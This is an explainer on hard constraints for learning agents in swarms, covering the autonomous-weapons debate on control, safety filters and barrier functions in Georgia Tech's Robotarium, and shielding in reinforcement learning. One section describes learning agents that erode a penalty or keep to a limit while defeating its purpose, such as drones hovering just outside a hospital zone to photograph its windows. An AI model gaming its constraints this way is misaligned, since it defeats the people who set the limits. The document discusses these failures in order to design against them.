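# Control by design: hard constraints on learning agents in swarms and other multi-agent systems

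## What a hard constraint on a learning swarm is

A hard constraint on a learning agent is a limit that holds for every action the agent takes, whatever it has learned and whatever it would gain by breaking the limit. Engineers and regulators use such limits where many machines or programs act at once and no person can check each one before it acts. These systems include drones and mobile robots, trading and pricing software, and weapons that select their own targets.

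In the Perdix test of 2016, the US Department of Defense released 103 small drones from a combat aircraft, and the drones arranged their own formation in the air. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), recounts that the testers were first asked for a flight plan for each drone. Nobody could supply one because every drone set its path in real time, so the planners had to move from "you need a flight plan" to "you need a box". Once such a swarm is released, its makers cannot predict where any one drone will be a minute later, but they may still be able to guarantee that no drone leaves the box, if something enforces its edges.

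Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe drones that adapt their paths but do not mention learning. Once a drone has learned from enough experience, its makers may also no longer know the rule it uses to pick its path.

### Agents, policies and swarms

An agent is a program or machine that repeatedly takes in observations and acts on them. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. A thermostat has a policy that its maker wrote down, while a learning agent starts with a poor policy and improves it from experience. The learned policy is often millions of numbers in a neural network, which people find hard to interpret even when they can inspect all of them.

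Reinforcement learning is a common way to train such a policy. The agent tries an action, its surroundings change, and a reward function, which people usually write beforehand, returns a number. The training procedure adjusts the policy so that actions with good results become more likely. Formally, it looks for the policy with the greatest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. To find better actions, the agent has to try some whose results are still unknown, and some of those may be dangerous. Whatever the reward function leaves out has no direct influence on the policy. In a group, the other agents are part of each agent's surroundings, so when they learn too, an action that once earned a high reward may later earn a low one.

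People sometimes call such agents "unsupervised". For swarms, the relevant meaning is that the agent learns without a person checking each step. In machine learning, the word has a stricter meaning, which is finding structure in unlabelled data. Reinforcement learning is not unsupervised in that sense, because the learner receives a reward that measures how well it did.

A swarm is a group of agents that interact locally towards a common goal. If people steer it, they steer the group as a whole. A swarm has no set size. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found experts who would accept two units and others who wanted at least forty, and themselves put more weight on whether the units coordinate. The drone show at the 2018 Winter Olympics used 1,218 aircraft but was hardly a swarm by that test, because an external computer commanded each drone.

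Where a limit can act depends on how the units coordinate. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, distinguishes centralised swarms from decentralised ones. In a centralised swarm, a leader or chain of leaders assigns tasks, which makes planning easier, but the swarm may fail if its leader does. In a decentralised swarm, the units agree on a plan, for instance by voting or auction, or just respond to their neighbours. This requires less communication and avoids a single point of failure, but the swarm's behaviour is harder to predict because each unit acts on local information. Many roboticists would use the word "swarm" only for the decentralised kind.

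### Why nobody can steer each agent live

The obvious alternative to fixing limits beforehand is to have a person watch and step in. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) lists what the operator needs: a continuous and accurate picture of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so, such as a permanent radio link. These conditions can go unmet even with one machine. For example, air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before their operators could switch them off. A swarm makes all three conditions harder to meet.

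Verbruggen explains that building a picture of the situation from live updates by every unit of a large swarm takes a great deal of bandwidth, while sending reports through a leader saves bandwidth but adds delay. The number of situations to keep track of also grows exponentially with the size of the group. If each drone could be in only one of two modes, ten drones would have 1,024 joint states, and 103 drones would have about 10³¹. Operators therefore tend to judge a swarm by what they can see of it, such as its shape, which does not always show how well the swarm is doing its task.

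A swarm needs time to rearrange itself after a command, and a second command that arrives before it has finished can do harm. Verbruggen gives the example of a swarm that has partly broken up. Repeated orders to regroup could scatter it further, so the operator would do better to send nothing. Roboticists call this "neglect benevolence", though an operator's instinct is to intervene when a machine goes wrong. Verbruggen concludes that swarms may not suit tasks that need constant control or quick decisions, as many military tasks do.

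The operator's commands also reach the group only indirectly. Verbruggen lists four methods. An operator can switch the swarm between ready-made behaviours, change a parameter such as the minimum distance between units, steer one unit and let the others respond, or alter the surroundings, for example with virtual "pheromones" that mark an area as one not to explore. The swarm itself can't carry out an order, because physically there are only the units, and the group's behaviour results from how they act on each other. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli go further, saying that controlling each unit directly would be impossible in practice and would lose the advantages of a swarm.

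Later research has weakened one of these worries, that a large swarm must overwhelm its operator. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) draws on field exercises that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran at army training sites built to resemble towns. IEEE Spectrum reported from DARPA-funded research that people could single-handedly manage more than 100 ground and air vehicles, and that in one demanding exercise over several days the workload exceeded their capacity only 3 percent of the time. This is good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but not that one person can check what each vehicle does, which Adams does not claim. In an account from Oregon State University, she says that a single human cannot drive so many vehicles, and that the commander picks a "play" and adjusts it slightly,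 as a quarterback does. A swarm with one commander may also need other people to run it. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the same DARPA programme, which divided the work among five roles, including an engineer for the health of the swarm and support staff in the field.

Watching individual units is hard even in easy conditions. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour. Small changes in swarm size from one clip to the next made little difference to accuracy, though participants reported a higher workload after a small reduction. When the swarm grew by eight drones at once, accuracy fell below that of people who had just watched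 a swarm of the same size. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most such monitoring in practice, and that the number of robots a person can manage depends on the task, the interface and the swarm.

Tests of single units do not reveal what the group will do, and no interface removes this difficulty. Suppose that each drone has a rule to move away from any neighbour closer than five metres. Two drones pass each other safely in a test. But if fifty fly in a narrow street, the ones in the middle may push the ones at the edge into a wall or across a boundary, although every drone follows its rule. Engineers call this emergent behaviour. Verbruggen notes that they can verify each unit against its specification without having verified the swarm, and that mathematical models of the whole often fail in practice because signals arrive out of sync and programmers build some randomness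 into every unit. Some of the experts whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consulted or cite regard emergent behaviour as inherently unpredictable, while others think that designers can predict at least its simple forms. Verbruggen thought a general solution possible in time, but a maker who has to launch a swarm before then needs a guarantee that does not depend on predicting the group in detail.

### Control by design and control in use

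The debate on autonomous weapons supplied the term "control by design" for control that people exercise in advance. Marcel Dickow distinguished it from "control in use" in April 2018, when the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), an independent research group with German government funding, presented a report on the human role at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. According to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018), he used control by design to mean the technical features that make human control of a machine possible, such as its interface, and control in use to mean the procedures people follow when they operate it. The ICRC, which credits iPRAW with the distinction, instead separates the two by stage, placing control by design in development and control in use in activation and operation. ICRAC, a committee of scholars who campaign for robot arms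 control, welcomed the distinction but added that whoever uses force in a particular situation must answer for it there, however well others designed the weapon.

On either reading, control by design in these sources mainly helps the person who will later be in charge. Verbruggen, who draws on iPRAW's *Focus on Human Control* (2019), describes it as building systems so that operators know enough about the machine and its surroundings before they decide, and can give input at set moments. A clear display and a working stop button would both count, but both are useless if nobody is watching.

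A hard constraint is a narrower form of control by design, because it has to work with nobody present. The closest idea in the 2018 discussion was Anja Dahlmann's "boxed autonomy", her term for the option with the least human involvement. People gather the information, set the safeguards and choose a failure mode in advance, and the machine follows that failure mode if it detects a problem. The Perdix planners' box is the same idea.

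In a 2019 statement, iPRAW told governments that limits in time and space can help a commander contain the bad effects of an autonomous system but do not make the system itself more predictable. The ICRC holds that such limits can make the consequences of using the system more predictable. These positions are compatible, because keeping a swarm inside a box protects everyone outside it from collisions without making the drones' movements within it any easier to predict.

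Later work on weapons treated fixed limits as a separate kind of control alongside supervision. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), proposes three kinds of control as a basis for international rules: controls on the weapon's parameters, such as the types of target; controls on the environment of use; and human supervision. UNIDIR (2022) described much the same three as widely accepted. Unlike supervision, limits on parameters and on the environment can hold without an operator.

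### Hard and soft constraints

A rule might forbid a drone from entering a zone such as the air above a hospital. If the rule is a hard constraint, the drone must stay outside the zone at every moment, under every policy that learning could produce, however much reward it could gain by entering.

A soft constraint makes the same requirement one aim to weigh against others. The designers might subtract a penalty from the reward each time the drone enters the zone. If a shortcut over the hospital earns the drone 12 extra points and the penalty is 10, the best policy takes the shortcut. If the penalty is 1,000, the best policy avoids the shortcut, but the drone still has to learn this, perhaps by entering a simulated zone many times, and a drone that has learned it imperfectly will still enter now and then.

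A budget is another soft constraint, such as an average of no more than one entry into the zone per hundred flights. If 103 drones each have an independent one percent chance of entering the zone, the probability that at least one enters on a given launch is 1 − 0.99¹⁰³, or about 64 percent. A limit on the average agent therefore does little to keep a whole swarm out of the zone. Warnings are also soft constraints when the operator or the software can override them.

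"Hard" describes how a limit relates to reward and learning, not whether it can break. A steel fence is a hard constraint even though a strong enough wind can blow it down.

### Five places where a limit can act

The no-entry rule can act at five points, which differ in what the drone's learning can affect and in who can change the rule.

In the *training objective*, the rule is a penalty in the reward, as above. The penalty shapes the policy before launch and is easy to add. A limit that acts only here is soft, because after launch nothing on board compares the drone's position with the zone, and compliance depends entirely on what the policy learned.

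The designers can build the rule into the policy itself, so that the network can only choose destinations outside the zone. The drone then cannot pick the hospital as a destination, however high the reward. The designers must still account for the path, since a straight line between two permitted points may cross the forbidden air. Later training may also rewrite the policy and remove the guarantee. The designers can prevent this by freezing the policy, so that its learned numbers no longer change in use, but the drone then cannot learn from experience after deployment.

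A safety filter is a component outside the policy. It receives each action that the policy proposes, together with the drone's position and speed, and calculates whether the drone could still stop short of the zone after taking it. The filter replaces any action that fails this test and lets the rest through. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs v²/2a, or 22.5 metres, to stop. A half-second delay in the electronics adds 7.5 metres, so the filter must step in at least 30 metres from the edge of the zone. If the drone relied on an operator who took five seconds to notice and respond, that delay would add 75 metres.

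A filter also needs a fallback action for the drone to take when the filter blocks the policy's proposed action. Hovering is a natural choice, though it drains the battery. The ICRC warns that even an immediate stop can be dangerous, as it would be for a self-driving car at speed on a busy highway, and that an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. In a swarm, one agent's fallback leaves the others less room. If a drone hovers at the entrance to a narrow street, the drone behind it may have no permitted move except to hover too, and so on down the line.

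A hard constraint can be built into the hardware. A separate circuit with its own position sensor could cut power to the motors at the boundary, whatever the main computer commands. A smaller battery would be a cruder limit, because it would put the hospital and everything else at that distance out of range. Verbruggen mentions an older limit of this type in the Aegis naval weapon system. A human has to insert a physical key before a missile can fire, which software cannot learn to do. However, an engineer may have to visit every machine to correct a mistake in a hardware constraint.

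*The surrounding environment.* A net over the hospital stops any drone of that size, including drones unknown to the net's owner. The virtual pheromones in Verbruggen's list also belong to the environment, but they only affect drones whose policies respond to them, and a policy can learn to respond differently. Someone other than the maker often controls the surroundings, which can be an advantage where the maker would profit from a looser rule. Commercial geofences, the digital boundaries that some drones carry, usually combine several of these points.

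The way a swarm is coordinated also affects where the filter runs. In a centralised swarm, one filter at the leader can check the whole plan before any drone moves, but losing the leader means losing the check. In a decentralised swarm, every drone has to carry its own filter. This arrangement copes well with the loss of a drone and suits a rule like the no-entry rule, which each drone can keep separately. It suits a rule such as "no more than ten drones above one street" much less well, because the number of drones above a street is a collective property, and a drone that senses only its nearest neighbours cannot count them all.

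### Three ways a limit can fail

The most obvious way a limit can fail is that the learning process changes it. Suppose the drones learned in simulation to avoid the hospital but continue learning in service, where the reward counts only fast deliveries. Each update makes them slightly more likely to take the shortcut over the hospital, until they no longer avoid it. Learning can also change a filter if the learning software has permission to write to the file that holds the zone's coordinates. The remedy is to keep the limit out of reach of the learning process, which requires checking whether training can alter each part of the drone, either directly or through another part.

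In other cases the learner obeys the limit but defeats its purpose. The hospital may have asked for the zone to protect its patients' privacy. A drone rewarded for clear pictures can hover one metre outside the boundary and point its camera at the windows, and the filter will allow every movement. A group can also defeat the purpose of a limit when no drone does anything objectionable by itself. If the zone exists to keep the air open for rescue helicopters, thirty drones waiting just outside it may block the approach. A stronger filter would not help, because the filter already works as intended. The designers have to state better what they want to prevent, and for a group of drones they may have to state it about the group as a whole.

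The assumptions behind a limit can also stop being true. The 30-metre figure above depends on the drone's brakes, the wind, the delay in the electronics and an accurate position. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that an adversary can jam or falsify satellite navigation. If a false signal shifts the drone's apparent position by 40 metres, the filter will calculate correctly but approve a movement that ends above the hospital. More generally, the ICRC points out that a system that is predictable in one environment may become unpredictable when the environment changes. In a swarm, the least secure assumptions are about other agents. A filter that keeps drones apart may depend on each neighbour running the same filter and braking when it should. This assumption fails when a second operator's drones arrive in the same street with different rules. Verbruggen expects prediction to be harder still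 where one emergent swarm meets another.

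## Mobile robots: barrier functions that filter every movement

The Robotarium at the Georgia Institute of Technology lets people anywhere in the world run their own code on a group of real robots. Users upload a program through a website and later download the data and a video. The staff do not know beforehand what a program will make the robots do, and some programs would make the robots collide, by mistake or on purpose. A safety filter therefore checks every movement command and changes those that would lead to a collision.

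Most users upload handwritten programs, but the filter works the same way for a learned policy because it uses only the proposed command and the robots' positions.

### A laboratory for strangers' code

The 12-by-14-foot arena resembles a hockey rink and holds up to 80 palm-sized wheeled robots, according to Georgia Tech's *Robotarium*. It opened in August 2017, after Magnus Egerstedt and his team had spent a year and a half on a miniature version that more than 100 research groups used. According to Campus Technology's *Georgia Tech Launches Facility for Remote Users to Control Robot Swarms* (2017), the team learned from that period to put a virtual barrier around each robot to prevent intentionally programmed collisions. The team also made the chargers wireless so that robots crowding around a charger could not short it and send sparks across the room.

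*The Robotarium* (Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2016) describes the miniature version. The user's program runs on the laboratory's server, which receives the robots' positions from an overhead camera and sends each robot a velocity command. Users cannot steer the robots in real time. This central layout suits a filter well because every command passes through one computer that the users do not control.

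In that design the filter was on by default, but a user could switch it off for a program that passed a safety test. The server first simulated the program 50 times, with random errors in the robots' starting positions, their motion and the camera readings. It added up the kinetic energy that the robots lost in collisions, D, and calculated a safety score S = 1 − D/D_max, where D_max is the most damage the laboratory would accept. If the scores for the whole group and for each robot were positive, the program could run without the filter. The limit was then no longer a hard constraint, because only the earlier test guarded against collisions. That may be reasonable for fixed code, but not for a policy that keeps learning after the test.

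The first outside experiments show why a filter was useful even with well-meaning users. In one, from the University of Texas at Dallas, six robots formed a hexagon. In another, from the University of Illinois, five robots had to meet while a sixth, malicious robot tried to stop them. The algorithms in both experiments treat robots as points with no size, so neither contains a rule against collisions. The filter let the researchers run the algorithms on real robots without rewriting them.

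### From a safe set to a permitted movement

The filter uses a barrier function h(x), where x is the state of the system, meaning the positions of all the robots and, in some versions, their speeds. Designers choose h so that h(x) ≥ 0 for every state in the safe set and h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state. For one robot in front of a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. The filter must ensure that a system that starts in the safe set stays there, a property engineers call forward invariance.

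It would not be enough to forbid movements that make h negative right now. A robot at full speed one centimetre from the wall is still in the safe set, but may be unable to stop. The filter instead limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The designers choose the positive constant γ. If the robot drives straight at the wall at speed v, h falls at rate v, and the condition becomes v ≤ γh. With γ = 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 50 centimetres per second when it is 50 centimetres away, but only 10 centimetres per second when 10 centimetres away. At worst, h shrinks as h(0)e^(−γt), which approaches zero but never reaches it.

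A larger γ lets the robot approach faster and makes the filter intervene later. Any positive γ keeps the robot safe in theory, but in practice the filter acts at intervals, and during an interval Δt the robot can travel a distance of γhΔt. If γΔt is greater than one, this exceeds the remaining distance h. In this example, a filter that runs 30 times per second therefore needs a γ of no more than 30 per second.

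For two robots, Pickem and colleagues use the squared distance between them minus the square of a minimum distance. Taking the derivative turns the rate condition into

2 × distance × closing speed ≤ γh

where the closing speed is the rate at which the distance shrinks. Suppose that the minimum distance is 8 centimetres and the robots are 20 centimetres apart. Then h is 0.2² − 0.08² = 0.0336 square metres, and with γ = 1 per second they may close at no more than 0.0336/0.4 = 0.084 metres per second.

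Many pairs of commands satisfy this condition, including one that stops both robots. The filter picks the pair closest to what the user's program proposed. If ûᵢ is the proposed velocity of robot i and uᵢ the velocity it will receive, the server solves

minimise Σ ‖uᵢ − ûᵢ‖²

subject to the rate condition for every pair of robots, a similar condition for the walls, and each robot's top speed. Mathematicians call this a quadratic program, because it minimises a sum of squares under linear constraints, and a computer can solve a small one within milliseconds. If the proposed commands already satisfy every constraint, the smallest change is no change, and the robots do exactly what the program asked.

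In the example, two robots drive at each other at 10 centimetres per second each, and the filter slows both to 4.2, which reduces their closing speed from 20 to the permitted 8.4. If one robot drives at 10 and the other stands still, the closing speed is 1.6 too high. The filter minimises the sum of the squared changes, so it splits the correction equally. It slows the first robot to 9.2 and makes the second back away at 0.8, even if a user told it to stay where it is.

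### How two robots share the duty to brake

So far the robots could change their velocity instantly. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, give each robot a limited acceleration, which matters for anything heavy or fast. Let d be the distance between the centres of robots i and j, w their closing speed, αᵢ and αⱼ the strongest braking of each, and D the distance that their centres must keep. If both brake as hard as they can, the closing speed falls at the rate αᵢ + αⱼ and reaches zero after w/(αᵢ + αⱼ) seconds. Meanwhile the gap shrinks by w²/(2(αᵢ + αⱼ)). The pair is safe if

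d − w²/(2(αᵢ + αⱼ)) ≥ D

Two robots approach each other at a closing speed of 2 metres per second. Each can brake at 1 metre per second squared, and their centres must stay at least 0.5 metres apart. If both brake, their combined deceleration is 2 metres per second squared, so they need 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre of spare distance and must start braking while their centres are at least 1.5 metres apart. If only one brakes, the deceleration is halved and the spare distance doubles to 2 metres, so braking must start while the centres are at least 2.5 metres apart.

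A delay of 0.1 seconds between measurement and braking adds 0.2 metres in both cases if the closing speed stays constant. If both robots are still accelerating towards each other, they close by 0.21 metres during the delay and reach a closing speed of 2.2 metres per second, from which they need another 1.21 metres to stop. The spare distance is then 1.42 metres instead of 1 metre.

For the filter, Wang and colleagues rearrange the condition into a barrier function:

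h = √(2(αᵢ + αⱼ)(d − D)) − w

The square root is the highest closing speed from which the pair can still stop in time, and h is how far their current closing speed is below that limit. In the example, h is zero when the two robots are 1.5 metres apart and about 0.83 metres per second when they are 2.5 metres apart. The closing speed counts only motion along the line between the robots, so the constraint does not limit how fast two robots can drive side by side. Wang and colleagues also replace γh in the rate condition with γh³, which restricts the robots less when h is large and more when it is near zero.

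A central computer can decide how much each robot should brake. Without one, the robots need a rule for dividing the work, and Wang and colleagues divide it in proportion to each robot's braking limit, α. Robot i takes on the share αᵢ/(αᵢ + αⱼ) of the constraint between it and robot j. Two robots with equal limits take half each, while a robot that can brake three times as hard as its neighbour takes three quarters. If both keep to their shares, they satisfy the full constraint without negotiating, but each has to know the other's position, velocity and braking limit.

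### From one pair to a swarm

A swarm is free of collisions if every pair of robots in it is, so a robot that sees only its neighbours can still do its full part in preventing them. The number of pairs is a problem for a central computer, however, since 100 robots form 4,950 pairs. Wang and colleagues prove that a robot can ignore any other robot beyond a certain distance, set by their top speeds and braking limits, because even the worst behaviour by both could not break the constraint yet.

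On a laptop, a central filter using this shortcut took about 12 milliseconds per step for 20 robots, 29 for 60 and 238 for 100. At 238 milliseconds, two robots with a closing speed of 2 metres per second would come almost half a metre closer between checks. When each robot solved only its own small problem, the time stayed between 6 and 8 milliseconds for all three group sizes.

Local filters have a different drawback, which is that without coordination they have to intervene earlier. In a simulation where 20 robots on a circle swapped places, the filters made the robots much slower near each other. Wang and colleagues then ran local filters on eight real wheeled robots, each programmed to drive straight to another's position through the same crowded centre. The robots stayed close to their straight lines at first, moved around each other in the middle and reached their destinations within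 about 15 seconds.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof covers robots that move as the equations describe, but real wheels slip and wireless packets get lost. Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt (2019) report in *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* that such disturbances had kept the Robotarium from running without supervision. Robots sometimes collided despite the filter, and a person then had to mark the experiment for a rerun.

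Their remedy leaves room for the worst disturbance within a stated range. They allowed each wheel's speed to be wrong by up to 5 radians per second, a fifth of its maximum, and required the rate condition to hold for every combination of errors in that range. There are infinitely many combinations, but the condition is linear in the errors, so the worst case always lies at a corner of the range. For a robot with two wheels, the filter has to check only four corners.

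Emam and colleagues tested this with 22 robots that started on a circle and repeatedly crossed to the opposite side, so that all their paths met in the middle. With the ordinary filter, at least one pair was closer than the limit for a total of 138 seconds, compared with zero for the robust filter. The average calculation time rose from 4.0 to 4.5 milliseconds. This is strong evidence that the original violations came from disturbances that the model had left out. The robust filter still assumes that disturbances stay within the stated range, and a wheel that slips by more than that can still cause a collision.

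The robust method was one of several changes that allowed the laboratory to run largely by itself. *The Robotarium* (Wilson, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2021) reports that over a year of autonomous operation, about 26 of 3,402 remote experiments (0.76 percent) failed in a way that required a person to step in. In a later test, reported in *GTernal* (Kim, Davis and colleagues), ten robots of a newer design ran 453 experiments in three days with six human interventions. This is a good record for a system that runs strangers' code all day. However, these figures count human interventions rather than collisions, and a robot can also need help for other reasons, such as frozen software.

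The filter also needs position data for everything around the robot. In the Robotarium, a tracking system supplies every robot's position, and staff control the arena. Outside it, a robot has to estimate its neighbours' positions from its own sensors, and a limit that depends on recognising what an object is adds another source of error. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* treats both positions and movements as uncertain and offers a probabilistic guarantee. Such a filter allows a small chance of collision by design, so somebody also has to choose how large that chance can be, and could later raise it.

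The guarantee also depends on neighbours cooperating. Suppose the filter in the braking example lets the two robots come within 1.5 metres of each other because both are expected to brake, but the second robot keeps its speed. When their centres reach the 0.5-metre limit, they are still closing at about 1.4 metres per second. A user of the Robotarium cannot choose to cause this, because the same filter governs every robot there.

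Elsewhere, a cautious designer can treat every unknown robot as a moving obstacle that will not brake. Wang and colleagues give a barrier that counts only the robot's own brakes and assumes that the obstacle holds its velocity. In the example, this barrier gives the 2-metre figure, so robots that do not trust their neighbours need twice the spare distance and the swarm is less dense. Even this barrier fails against a robot that speeds up to cause a crash. If the attacker can accelerate as hard as the first robot can brake, the closing speed does not fall until the attacker reaches its top speed. Earlier work on pairs of aircraft looked for manoeuvres that are safe whatever the other pilot does, but Wang and colleagues note that the calculation can require too much computing even for two aircraft. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt,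 2016) describes an approach between full trust and none, in which each robot estimates the unknown dynamics of its neighbours, and reports a test of the filter on one large robot and three small ones. This helps when a neighbour's braking ability is unknown, but not necessarily when the neighbour does not brake.

### When no permitted movement is left

Each neighbour adds a constraint that rules out some of a robot's possible movements. In a narrow corridor, a robot may have one neighbour coming towards it, which requires it to reverse, and another close behind, which requires it to go forward. No movement satisfies both constraints, so the quadratic program has no solution and the filter has no command to send.

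The barrier in the braking example does not guarantee that full braking, the obvious fallback action, is safe. It only requires the robots to bring their *closing* speed to zero. If one robot drives at 2 metres per second towards another that stands still, the formula gives 1 metre of spare distance, as before, but only because it relies on the standing robot to accelerate out of the way. If both brake, the moving robot needs 2 metres to stop and runs into the other.

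Wang and colleagues therefore construct a stricter barrier, under which a robot can always stop safely. They draw a circle around each robot's braking path and require the two circles to stay the minimum distance apart. For the standing robot, this raises the required distance between the centres from 1.5 to 2.5 metres. Whenever the quadratic program has no solution, the robot brakes to a halt as hard as it can and waits until a permitted movement appears. The drawback is that the stricter filter intervenes earlier. In a simulation of two robots on crossing paths, it changed the commands for 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.5 for the ordinary filter.

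Stopping works well for a wheeled robot on a flat floor, which uses little energy and harms nobody while it waits. But a robot that has stopped safely may never start again. When two robots meet head-on, each can have a command to go forward and a constraint that forbids it. Both then stand still, meeting every safety condition but not completing their tasks. Engineers call this deadlock, which Wang and colleagues define as a robot not moving although its program commands it to.

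Random nudges are a poor way to free robots that block each other, since two robots can dodge to the same side, as people do in a corridor. Wang and colleagues borrowed from traffic rules and gave every robot the same bias to the left of its intended direction, so that robots blocking each other circle clockwise until they are free. This works only if a robot still has some permitted movement. Otherwise, it has to wait for others to move. Robots can also end up in livelock, where they keep moving without making progress, because the filter has no information about the program's goal.

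The Robotarium uses a cruder method when robots drive to their starting places or back to the chargers. Kim and colleagues explain that if a robot has hardly moved for a set time and is still away from its goal, the software temporarily gives it a random goal elsewhere in the arena. The collision filter stays on. These detours are acceptable because the robot's route doesn't matter on such trips, but they could ruin the result of a user's experiment.

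### Filters on very small drones

A drone has less room for error than a wheeled robot because it cannot stay still without power, and its motors have to keep it upright as well as steer it. *Invariant Set Distributed Explicit Reference Governors for Provably Safe On-Board Control* (Convens, Merckaert and colleagues, 2021) describes motors at their limit as the main cause of instability in free flight, because a motor already at full power cannot push harder to correct a tilt. A collision filter that commands a sharp turn can therefore make the drone unstable and cause it to crash.

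Their alternative, a reference governor, changes the drone's target and leaves the low-level commands to an ordinary flight controller. If a user orders a drone to a point five metres away, the controller might command more thrust than the motors can produce. The governor instead sets an intermediate target and moves it towards the real one only as fast as the drone can follow without breaking a limit. The limits cover motor voltage, walls, obstacles and the distance to other drones. The designers work out the safe thresholds in advance, so the drone does not have to solve an optimisation problem in flight.

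This lets the method run on board a 35-gram quadrotor with 192 kilobytes of memory, 500 times per second. An earlier barrier filter for small quadrotors needed a computer on the ground, which solved one central problem 50 times per second. In the experiments of Convens and colleagues, the drones coordinated safely without precomputed paths, while a simpler navigation method used for comparison led to instability and collisions. Their proof still assumes that all drones cooperate and that each knows the location of every obstacle within its sensing range.

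### Policies that learn behind the filter

Jain, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *JaxRobotarium*, a fast simulator in which groups of robots learn by reinforcement learning. The learned policies can then run in the real Robotarium. The policy proposes a movement, a controller turns it into a velocity, and finally the barrier filter corrects that velocity. The researchers trained policies with four learning algorithms on eight tasks. In the warehouse task, where robots must carry goods between zones, and the navigation task, where each robot must reach its own goal, the average number of collisions was 0.0 for all four algorithms.

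The same policies differed widely in how well they performed their tasks. In the warehouse, one algorithm's robots averaged 1.7 deliveries per run and another's made none. In navigation, success rates ranged from 60 to 100 percent. A filter can prevent a bad policy from doing harm without making it better at its task. The zero collision counts come from a simulation in which the robots move as the filter's equations predict. They confirm that the filter holds for whatever the policies learned, but they don't show whether it would hold if the wheels slipped. A policy trained only behind a filter may also never have learned to avoid collisions itself, so switching the filter off later because of a clean record would be risky.

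Learning can help with deadlock, which the filter leaves unsolved. Amir, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoDe*, keep the engineers' controller with its safety constraints and let each robot learn one additional constraint. At every step the robot's policy looks at its surroundings, receives messages from nearby robots and produces a suggested action a and a radius b. The robot must then choose an action u with

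‖u − a‖ ≤ b

and must satisfy all the original constraints as well. If b is small, the learned policy almost dictates the movement. If b is large, the engineers' controller decides. The policies learned to tighten the radius in crowded places and relax it where the way was clear.

The design lets the optimisation loosen the learned constraint, at a high penalty, when it conflicts with the original safety constraints, which cannot be loosened. Learning can therefore only remove options from the safe set, so the policy can adapt without being able to relax the safety limits. Amir and colleagues assume that the safety constraints always leave at least one permitted action, so their method also has the problem of crowded states.

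In a test of ReCoDe, two teams of real robots, six in all, had to swap ends of a corridor 90 centimetres wide. They often deadlocked under the ordinary controller but got past each other with the learned constraints. Across four simulated tasks, ReCoDe earned on average 18 percent more reward than the next best method, and it needed about a twentieth of the training samples that learning from scratch did. The comparison included a form of shielding, a kind of filter that engineers can also compute from logical rules, and a method in which learning tunes the parameters of the barrier functions.

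Letting a learning process tune the filter's parameters gives it more influence over the limit, and some parameters are more dangerous to tune than others. Wang and colleagues prove that the filter can relax the rate condition while it runs without losing the guarantee, because h still cannot cross zero. This gives robots more room, and in their two-robot simulation it cut the time the filter interfered from 4.5 to 2.9 seconds. In practice, the interval between checks limits how far the filter can relax the condition. Letting learning reduce the minimum distance D is more dangerous because it would change what the limit forbids.

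GCBF+ and similar methods learn the whole barrier function. An engineer can easily write down h for two discs on a flat floor, but a good formula may be very hard to find for drones with complicated dynamics among many obstacles, so these methods use a neural network instead. Training adjusts the network until, in a large sample of states, h is positive where the group is safe and negative where it is not, and some available action keeps h from falling too fast. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023) surveys this field, including the question of how to verify such controllers.

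Verification is difficult because the theorem behind the filter holds only if these conditions are met in every state, and training checks only a sample. A network that satisfies them in 99.9 percent of a million sampled states still violates them in a thousand. Robots may reach such states more often than chance would predict, because a policy rewarded for speed tends to find any gap that lets it go faster. Until someone proves that the network meets the conditions throughout the region where the robots operate, a learned barrier sits outside the policy, as a hard constraint does, but lacks a hard constraint's guarantee. Like a policy with a built-in limit, the network must also be verified again after any further training.

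## Simulated agents: shields that block unsafe actions while they learn

A barrier function suits continuous motion, but someone has to find a formula for it. If a world has a finite number of states and the agents act in turns, as in many simulations, a computer can instead work out which states are safe. The result is a shield, in effect a table of the actions permitted in each state. An agent can then learn by trial and error without ever trying a forbidden action.

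*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to learning agents by adapting an earlier method that enforced rules on other software while it ran.

### A rule, a model and a game

The shielding method requires a formal rule, a model of the world, and a game between the agent and everything it does not control. In one example, the agent operates the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and must learn to save energy.

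The rule is a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. For the tank it begins

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

where G means "always" and ∧ means "and". The rest of the formula makes the valve keep each new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. Shields of this type enforce rules that say something never happens, because a breach of such a rule shows at a definite moment. "The robot eventually arrives" is a different type of rule, since a robot that is still on its way may yet arrive.

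The model describes what might happen next. It can be crude, but it must include every event that could affect whether the rule is kept. In the tank's model, one to two litres of water flow in per second when the valve is open, and zero to one litre flows out. The model leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the designers do not know and the agent has to learn.

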